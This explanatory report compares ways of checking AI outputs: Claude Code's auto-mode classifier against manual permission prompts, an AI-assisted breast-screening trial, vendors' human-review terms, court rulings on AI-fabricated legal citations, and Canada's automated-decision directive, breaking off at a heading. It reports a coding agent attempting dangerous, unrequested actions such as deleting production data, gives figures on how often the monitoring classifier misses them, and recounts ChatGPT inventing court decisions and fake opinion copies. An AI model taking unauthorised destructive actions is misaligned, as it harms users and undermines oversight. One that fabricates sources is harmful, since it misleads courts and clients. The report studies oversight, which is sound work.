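When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task, or asks the user. The user also gets a notification and can approve a retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

These thresholds depend on how often the classifier blocks actions, regardless of the stakes. One blocked attempt to delete a production database may lead only to a notification, while three blocked downloads bring back the prompts. This makes sense if the block has already prevented the harm, because a person is then needed mainly to get the stuck task moving. The damage comes from harmful actions that the classifier mistakenly allows, and Claude Code doesn't ask anyone about those.

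A few actions trigger a prompt for other reasons. Claude Code asks the first time Claude uses its file-reading tools outside the project's folders. Users can write rules that require a prompt, for instance before every push of code to a shared repository. Claude Code also never automatically approves a command it recognises as deleting a critical location, such as the user's whole home folder. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode unless someone chooses another mode. Their starting level of checking depends on the kind of data they handle and is set before anyone knows what a session will involve.

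### A dangerous command among routine ones

To compare auto mode with manual approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

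The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). In the earlier example, where prompts break even at a catch rate of one third, each prompt would cost 17 cents and save about 7 cents at the testers' rate.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only some of the misses, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some of the decline could also be a selection effect, if testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

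The results suggest that having a person check each command in addition to the classifier would add very little. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, while auto mode blocked 800 that testers approved. Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode alone.

The main problem with the study is that the testers had no project of their own at risk. A developer might look more carefully at a command that could delete a year of their own work than at one in a test environment. The cash experiments in the previous section had a similar limitation. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

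Anthropic commissioned and published the study, and it sells the product that did well in the comparison. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest design flaws to reverse, but the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past auto mode.

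The study didn't cover false alarms. Anthropic had measured those separately in March, using 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Claude can usually try another approach when this happens, so a false alarm is a fairly minor problem.

### Whether developers look harder at dangerous requests

Each tester saw only one planted command, and it was always dangerous, so the study can't show whether people check serious requests more carefully than trivial ones. Developers say they do in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered survey questions about permissions, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access,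 and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. The way they sort requests by risk resembles the tiers in auto mode.

The same survey contains signs of fatigue. Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee said that always paying attention to the requests "really is exhausting".

Wu and colleagues' results are more worrying for consequence-based triage. They asked developers about seven kinds of action, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and changing production settings. Overall, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm did so more often than the others for six of the seven kinds.

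Developers who knew about the risks didn't report taking more care either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how many actions they approved. The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers, so it can't establish causes, but it weakens the assumption that people with more at stake will check more.

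Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other kinds of risky action without looking closely. Perhaps people check better when they have something concrete to examine, but people who inspect diffs may just be more careful in general.

Users could also decide in advance which consequences matter to them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with people who weren't software professionals. The participants wrote rules for a simulated agent about consequences such as spending money, sending messages, deleting things and seeing private information.

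Salerno and colleagues report that 113 participants supervised a simulated day of the agent's actions. User-written rules blocked fewer actions that went beyond the user's request than either approving each action or having a model review them. For most rules, participants had chosen "ask", which returned the decision to them as a prompt during the day. Sorting actions by consequence didn't help much because the top tier relied on a person's approval, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

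### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, where people did have their own projects at risk. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its automated safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. An action that users could fully reverse on their own computer scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10.

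Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only sessions that the safety system flagged, so they don't show how often serious harm happens across all sessions, where the comparison could be reversed. For example, if the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then 100,000 sessions of each kind would include 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged auto mode sessions with serious unrequested harm. Anthropic's article gives no flagging rates, so nobody outside the company can rule out a reversal.

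Users had also chosen their mode, because auto mode wasn't yet the default, and people who approved actions manually might have been working on riskier systems. The data are therefore weaker evidence of which mode is safer than the experiment is, but they are useful because the harm was real.

In March, Anthropic had published a less favourable figure for auto mode. Its classifier missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. In each case, an employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

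In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A system can therefore judge the stakes correctly and still allow the wrong action. Independent tests in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found far more misses when requests left unclear what the agent was allowed to change.

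### Where people still step in

Without constant prompts, people can still watch an agent and interrupt it. The study of agent use by Anthropic that the first section described found that this becomes more common with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

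Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Irreversible actions still need a check beforehand, because monitoring comes too late for them.

At the 0.8% rate of irreversible actions in Anthropic's study, an agent that asked permission only for those actions would ask about four times in 500 actions, but it is difficult to identify which four they are.

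The study found human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. The drop doesn't show that people withdraw when more is at stake, because complexity doesn't measure stakes. Writing a compiler, one of Anthropic's examples of a complex task, may put nothing at risk, but a simple one-line change to a live payment system could do serious damage.

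Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. But testers in the experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and even those who had seen few prompts caught only about 17%. Anthropic's position is hard to reconcile with these results unless people review much better when they know the system, have something to lose and see only a few prompts. They might, but the experiment didn't test that kind of review.

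To follow the advice without going back to approving everything, a user can stay in auto mode and add a rule that requires a prompt before specific commands, such as those that change the production system. These prompts will be rare enough that the user may read them, but the user still needs to know what each command will do.

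## Breast screening: human readings allocated by an AI risk score

In a Swedish breast screening trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), researchers used an AI risk score to decide which mammograms, or X-ray images of the breast, a second radiologist should read. They then followed the women for two years and counted the cancers that screening hadn't found. This gave them a measure of harm, which Anthropic's experiment lacked because the dangerous commands that testers approved never ran.

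### From two readers to one

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. The same rule applies to all women screened, most of whom are healthy. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

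Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Examinations that the system failed to score got standard double reading. Radiologists always made the final decision about whether to recall a woman for more tests.

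As well as allocating readings, the AI showed radiologists the risk score of every examination and marked suspicious areas on those scoring 8 or above. The researchers asked them to read each image without the marks first, and to recall women in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Lång and colleagues published in 2023, shows where radiologists found cancers in the AI-supported group.

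| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Only 7% of the women had a score of 10, but they had 85% of the cancers that radiologists found.

### Sorting by likelihood when the stakes are equal

A missed cancer could kill any of these women, so the programme can't rank mammograms by stakes the way the office worker ranks a birthday message below a contract clause. The images also take about the same time to read. The earlier formula multiplies likelihood, catch rate and loss, and here it is mainly likelihood that varies. Radiologists found cancer over 350 times as often at a score of 10 as at scores of 1 to 7, so a second reading is probably worth far more at a score of 10.

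The stakes aren't exactly equal, because some cancers kill quickly and others would never cause any harm. But nobody knows which kind a woman has until the cancer is found, so a programme can't use the difference to decide who should read her mammogram.

The score is an imperfect guide to where a second reading helps, because it estimates how likely a woman is to have cancer, while a second reading is useful only if the first radiologist misses the cancer. An obvious tumour will probably score 10, but almost any radiologist would spot it. In earlier studies of the same version of Transpara, 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored 10, compared with only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Most interval cancers show no highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, so even a second reader would often have missed them. Still,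 a second radiologist who reads only images that score 10 cannot catch any of the other 55%. It would be better to rank images by how likely the first radiologist is to be wrong, but that is harder to estimate.

### The cancers that screening missed

In the interim analysis, radiologists did 46,345 readings with AI support and 83,231 without, a reduction of 44.3%. At 50 examinations an hour, this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work. Radiologists found 244 cancers with AI support and 203 without. In each group, 1.5% of women came back for tests and turned out not to have cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the later analysis of all the women, in which the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without, and the reduction in workload was almost the same.

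Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer of the dangerous ones, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, including any diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

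The researchers designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method isn't worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the upper limit of that interval was just below the margin of 1.20.

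The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, but this doesn't establish that AI support reduced them, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes the reduction as nonsignificant, although a Barcelona radiologist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called it "clinically relevant".

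The researchers did consider the stakes when they chose the margin, weighing interval cancers against workload. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The interim figures suggest that radiologists would do about 92,000 fewer readings for those women, or roughly 2,600 fewer for each extra cancer. Before a programme can call a method safe, it has to decide whether that exchange would be acceptable, which is a question of values.

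Gommers and colleagues also report sensitivity, the share of cancers that the whole screening process detected. It was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from a drop in interval cancers. Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the interval cancer rate was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been detected within two years. Some might have been found at the next screening, when they were larger and harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment, a problem known as overdiagnosis.

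In the interim analysis, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers (ones that haven't invaded the surrounding tissue) with AI support and 38 without it. Lång and colleagues say the increase could be a concern because some in situ cancers never progress. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers in the full trial were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48). But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

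### What the remaining radiologist adds

At least one radiologist still read every woman's mammogram in MASAI. For mammograms with risk scores of 1 to 7, this took about 100 hours per cancer found, so people running a screening programme might be tempted to stop having radiologists read them.

Denmark's Capital Region has used a similar rule since November 2021, with one radiologist for low-risk examinations and two for the rest. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, reports that radiologists found 14 cancers among 53,438 low-risk examinations. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which the radiologist could look at but the AI could not. A human check can therefore catch errors because the person has different information, even if they are no better than the AI at reading a single image. Women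 also supplied information in MASAI, where about a quarter of the recalls in the single-reading group were for symptoms they had reported, such as a lump.

The Danish results broadly agree with MASAI's. According to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, reading work fell by 33.5% after the change, the share of women found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. However, the study compared two periods and was not randomised. Women in the later period appear to have waited longer since their previous screening, which would have given tumours more time to grow. As of February 2026, the programme had not yet reported interval cancers.

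A Spanish trial went further and gave low-risk mammograms no human reader. Its abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, reports a 63.6% reduction in radiologists' workload and a rise in detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to meet the trial's standard for non-inferiority. The extra recalls came from the examinations that radiologists read, since only a radiologist's reading could lead to a recall. The detection rate doesn't show how many cancers were in the unread images. Researchers would have to count interval cancers to find out.

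Extra recalls also reduce the time saved. Vejborg estimates that one follow-up examination takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings. At that rate, the 44 extra recalls in MASAI's interim analysis would cancel out only about 4% to 6% of the saved readings, but a larger increase in recalls could cancel out a much larger share.

### How far the result carries

MASAI tested the sorting rule together with the scores and marks that radiologists saw. The rule explains why they did less work, but the scores and marks more likely explain why they found more cancers, because removing second readers shouldn't improve detection. The trial therefore can't show whether the rule would have been safe on its own.

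Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected low scores to reduce recalls of healthy women and high scores to reduce missed cancers. But a low score could also lead radiologists to miss a cancer. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The experiment was small and included unusually many AI errors. If this happened in MASAI, it was rare or offset by better detection of other cancers, since interval cancers didn't rise by as much as 20%. But Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much once studies show that it is safe. The trial didn't test whether radiologists lose skill over years of working with it.

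Breast screening is an unusually stable task. The radiologists in MASAI, most of them very experienced, answered the same question about every image at one centre, using one type of mammography machine and one version of the AI. The office worker's AI assistant, by contrast, handles tasks ranging from birthday messages to contracts, and its provider can replace the model at any time.

Cut-offs can shift even in screening. Transpara's developers had calibrated the scale so that about 10% of examinations would get each score, but only 7% of those in MASAI scored 10. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's system in Britain's National Health Service, found that the threshold had to be reset when 12 sites ran the system on new patients. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, found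 so much variation in accuracy that it recommends local validation before any new programme relies on the pooled figure. England launched a trial of AI-aided screening in November 2026. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), and could show whether the benefits also appear in another health system.

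The Swedish researchers also knew roughly how many cancers to expect at each AI score before they relied on the scores. Others had tested the same version of the AI on past mammograms, including those of 114,421 Danish women whose later diagnoses were on record. The office worker has no comparable record for the assistant's answers about contracts.

Most importantly, biopsies confirmed the cancers that radiologists had found, and two years of follow-up revealed many that they had missed. Naito's objection that institutions see only the errors their reviewers detect therefore applies much less to breast screening than to most AI-assisted work.

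A company could copy this method by randomly assigning AI outputs to two checking rules and comparing the losses that followed. But it would need many outputs, and errors that eventually surface. The MASAI researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 women for at least an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase in interval cancers, which affect fewer than 2 women in 1,000. A firm that asks its AI assistant 200 contract questions a year could not detect such a difference.

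Measuring outcomes also takes time. The interval-cancer results came out almost five years after the trial began. By then, the Danish programme had replaced Transpara 1.7.0, the version MASAI tested, with version 2.1.0. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run newer versions on them. This would show whether a new version would have assigned each woman to one reader or two, but not how radiologists would have responded to its scores and marks.

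## AI companies' usage terms and court rules on verification

Few organisations can follow up their errors for two years, as the Swedish researchers did. AI companies and courts instead require checks without anyone first assessing the particular output. The companies require a person to review what the AI produces in certain fields, such as medicine and housing. Courts expect lawyers to verify every past judgment, statute or other source of law they cite, whatever the case is worth.

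### Review by field

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" any high-risk recommendation from Claude. The review must happen before the advice reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone carries out the decision. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, a licence if the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. Anyone who uses Claude this way must also tell the person affected that AI was involved.

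OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The previous version used "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording covers any step, such as a transaction or a submission, that has a real effect on someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. A separate clause requires "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" when customers build or offer tools that give people tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence.

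| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Legal advice; medicine; investment and tax advice; credit; insurance; housing; employment; education and credentials; access to healthcare; public benefits and services; legal status and adjudication | Critical infrastructure; education; housing; employment; finance and credit; insurance; law; medicine; essential government services; product safety components; national security, intelligence and law enforcement; migration |
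| Other fields | Not covered | Possibly covered, since the list gives examples |
| Reviewer | A qualified person who can change the recommendation | A human, or a licensed professional for licensed advice |
| Timing | Before delivery or implementation | Not specified |
| Penalty | A warning, or limited, suspended or terminated access | Loss of access or other penalties |

Anthropic's list omits law enforcement decisions because its policy bans them altogether. The company also has separate rules for machines that could injure people, such as vehicles and surgical equipment. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and the machine's safety limits can't depend on the AI's output.

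### What the terms leave open

Anthropic doesn't define a meaningful review, and OpenAI doesn't define human review. If a nurse at an insurance company reviewed 300 AI-recommended refusals in a working day, or about one every 90 seconds, the insurer would struggle to call the reviews meaningful, but it wouldn't have broken any numerical limit. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or asks customers to measure that share, so a customer could comply with a review that catches almost none.

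Customers also have to work out whether the rules cover a use, and they don't cover every use where an error would be costly. The office worker's question about leaving a supplier's contract is a legal one, but Anthropic's legal category covers advice to an individual, and the policy exempts business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. The firm could therefore lose $50,000 on an answer that Anthropic's policy didn't require anyone to review. OpenAI's rule might not help either, because the terms don't specify whether a worker who skims the answer before sending the email has done the human review.

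These boundaries have changed. In 2025, Anthropic said that its requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The current version depends on whether the output concerns an individual, so it clearly covers an employer that uses Claude to rank job applicants. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that journalism is no longer on the high-risk list. The new categories protect the individual who receives advice or is the subject of a decision, regardless of how many other people an output reaches, even though a false news story can mislead far more people than a bad rejection letter.

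Anthropic sorts decisions by consequence within some fields. Where the law allows it, nobody has to review a decision to pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered or grant a public benefit, provided the decision is wholly favourable to the individual. This focuses human attention on refusals, where the individual bears the loss, but it also lets the AI's output determine whether a person looks at the case. Reviewers who see only refusals won't learn how often the AI approves things by mistake. A mistaken approval can also harm the individual, who might have to repay a benefit years later.

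Enforcement is difficult because the review happens on the customer's side, after the model has answered. Both companies monitor how people use their products, which can reveal some kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, describes a ban on ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed community of experts. A skipped review leaves much less evidence. Neither policy requires customers to keep records of their reviews, and it isn't clear that either company has ever penalised a customer for skipping one. Anthropic's disclosure rule may help a little, since someone who knows that AI was involved in a refusal can ask who reviewed it.

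### Every authority, whatever the case is worth

In the best-known case on fabricated citations, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers opposing an airline's motion to dismiss a personal injury claim cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline and the court questioned these decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such decisions, notes that the judge was punishing the lawyers' refusal to correct the record as well as the original error.

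Rule 11, a general rule of procedure in American federal courts, already made lawyers responsible for the filings they signed, so *Mata* didn't create a new duty.

The High Court in London stated the duty more fully in *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025). Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them in their work. They have the same duty when they rely on somebody else's AI research, much as they are responsible for a trainee's work. The court also expected the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure lawyers comply.

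The court decided *Ayinde* together with another case and applied the same duty to check citations in both, although the sums at stake were very different. *Ayinde* was a homeless man's dispute with a London council, and his lawyers cited five cases that didn't exist. The other was a claim for £89.4 million, in which 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 is less uniform, making the level of verification depend on the AI tool and the task. Vaquill, a legal data company, quotes the opinion in a guide to Charlotin's database. A newer change to court rules, mentioned in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), is closer to *Ayinde* and requires verification that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited".

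### How often courts find fabricated material

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases for his database by November 23, 2026. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most cases involve fake citations, but he also records false quotations and filings that misdescribe real cases. A case may end in a warning instead of a penalty, and the database can't include errors that no court noticed.

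Most of the people involved weren't lawyers. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. Only 18 clearly involved lawyers acting for someone else.

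In October 2026, Vaquill counted the American entries involving lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that point. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping that publicity around *Mata* would prevent similar mistakes, a hope he later called naive. The increase in entries doesn't prove that lawyers became less careful, because many more of them were using AI and people were looking harder for fake citations.

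The worldwide quarterly total has started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the tools' error rate has fallen, and lawyers may be checking no more than before. He also thinks the total is relatively small. He may be right, but we can't turn his count into a rate because nobody knows how many filings contain AI research.

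### Known stakes and an easy check

These cases are a good test of the three assumptions behind consequence-based triage because two of the assumptions clearly hold. A lawyer can see the stakes, since a judge will rely on the filing and an opponent has good reason to attack it. More checking also catches more errors, at least when a cited case doesn't exist. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, has a free tool that finds a case from its citation.

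Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, each takes two minutes to look up, and the lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. Checking them all would cost $300. Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 among the American entries in which a lawyer had to pay something. If that were the only possible loss and the check caught every fake, checking would save money on average when more than one such brief in ten contained a fake case. Counting a possible suspension and the damage to the client, checking would be worthwhile even if far fewer briefs contained fakes.

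Knowing that the stakes are high is not enough to ensure that people check AI outputs. Hundreds of lawyers in the database skipped a quick citation check in documents they knew a judge would read. The database can't show what share of lawyers do this, because it doesn't include those who looked up their citations and removed the fakes.

### Why they didn't check

One reason is that lawyers thought errors were very unlikely. The lawyer who did the research in *Mata* told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. Someone who believes the error rate is zero has no reason to check, however high the stakes. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer used CoCounsel, a research tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, and the appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains even when a trusted company provides the tool. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination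 rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up real documents before answering.

Other lawyers relied on a colleague or client. The lawyer who signed the filing in *Mata* hadn't done the research and didn't read the cases, because he trusted a longtime colleague. In the £89.4 million claim, the solicitor relied on his client's research. Someone reading a colleague's draft can wrongly assume that the colleague has already checked it.

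Courts can't always trust such explanations. In *People v. Crabill*, a Colorado lawyer discovered the fake cases before a hearing, didn't tell the court, and then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

In the Australian migration case *Valu v. Minister for Immigration* (2025), a lawyer who was unwell and short of time asked ChatGPT for a summary of cases. He thought it read well and put it into his submissions without checking the details.

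A check done before the last AI edit can miss errors that the edit adds. In *United States v. Czartorski*, a 2025 case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer found relevant cases, then entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight favourable arguments. The filing contained three fabricated cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which lawyers used AI to revise a brief and didn't verify its citations.

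People may use AI without realizing it. *The Guardian*, quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), reported that a senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary case in the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI-generated answer. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". A rule limited to AI research might not have prompted this prosecutor to check the case, but a rule covering every authority would apply regardless of where the citation came from.

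People don't always check properly after being caught, either. In *Leiske*, the corrected brief removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for an American campaign group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. Another litigant, without a lawyer, got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained further hallucinations. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who doubted a chatbot's answer asked the same chatbot about it.

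### The case for a uniform rule

Under a uniform rule, people don't have to predict how much an output matters or judge how likely it is to be wrong. The lawyer in *Mata* would have misjudged that likelihood under any scheme that required him to estimate it. Because the rule was uniform, his opinion of ChatGPT did not change what he had to do.

The rule is also much easier to enforce than the companies' terms. A fake citation stays in the filing, where an opponent or a judge can look it up years later. The court doesn't have to find out what the lawyer did or how long it took, and the lawyer can't easily argue that the case was too small to justify a check.

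Fake citations also harm people who had no say in whether the citations were checked. An opponent has to pay someone to search for cases that don't exist, and a judge may repeat them. In 2025, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order in which a judge had apparently used false quotations from AI. A lawyer who judges the stakes only by the value of the client's claim will overlook these harms.

Penalties, however, depend heavily on what happens after someone notices the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), an American appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. This encourages lawyers to be honest once caught, but it may do less to encourage them to check beforehand. In Vaquill's count, only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers were marked as including a professional sanction.

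### The case against it

The main burden of verification is time. Looking up 30 cases takes an hour, but confirming that each one supports the point, at 20 minutes per case, takes ten hours and costs $3,000. That is easily worth paying in a claim for £89.4 million, but not in a dispute over $5,000. A lawyer with a small case could reasonably cite fewer authorities, which would also save the judge time.

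A uniform rule can also direct attention to the errors that are easiest to find. Hicks explains which check catches each kind of mistake in AI legal work. Looking up a citation exposes a fake case, but a lawyer has to read a real case carefully to see whether it supports the argument. Finding out whether a later court has overturned it takes a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated past decisions. Only a lawyer who knows the client is likely to notice that a brief concedes a point unnecessarily. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes made that last mistake. As AI invents fewer cases, looking up citations will catch a smaller share of the errors, and a lawyer who has done it may wrongly feel that the brief is safe.

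The check may become routine too, like the permission prompts in Claude Code. Some courts ask lawyers to certify that they have verified AI output, but every lawyer who signed a filing with fake cases had already taken responsibility for it. Lawyers could easily sign the certification without thinking, too. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule and decided against it. The Ninth Circuit required certification for two years, but only from a firm it had sanctioned.

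Repetition weakens a check less when the check doesn't depend on a person's attention. Software can compare every citation in a brief with the Free Law Project's collection of more than 18 million and flag those it can't find, and it works as well on the thirtieth citation as on the first. A person still has to look into the flagged citations, since a real case may be missing from the collection. There is no comparable lookup for whether an insurer should refuse a claim or a doctor should change a dose, so AI companies couldn't simply copy the courts' rule.

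People without lawyers are the hardest group for any such rule to help. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases in Vaquill's count, and some have their job or home at stake. A free lookup tool lets them check whether a case exists, but many won't know to check, or be able to tell whether a real case supports their argument. Under Tiulkanov's flowchart they shouldn't use ChatGPT for this, but many do because they can't get a lawyer.

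## Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Anthropic and OpenAI list the fields in which a person must review AI outputs, but Canada's federal government scores each system separately. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people or businesses, its staff answer a questionnaire about the likely consequences. The score puts the system in one of four levels, which determines whether a person has to make the final decision.

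The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to about 97 federal institutions. It took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply. The government amended it in April 2023 and gave departments a year to bring existing systems into line with the main new requirements. The latest amendments date from 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, they increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable and improve testing and monitoring.

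### What each level requires

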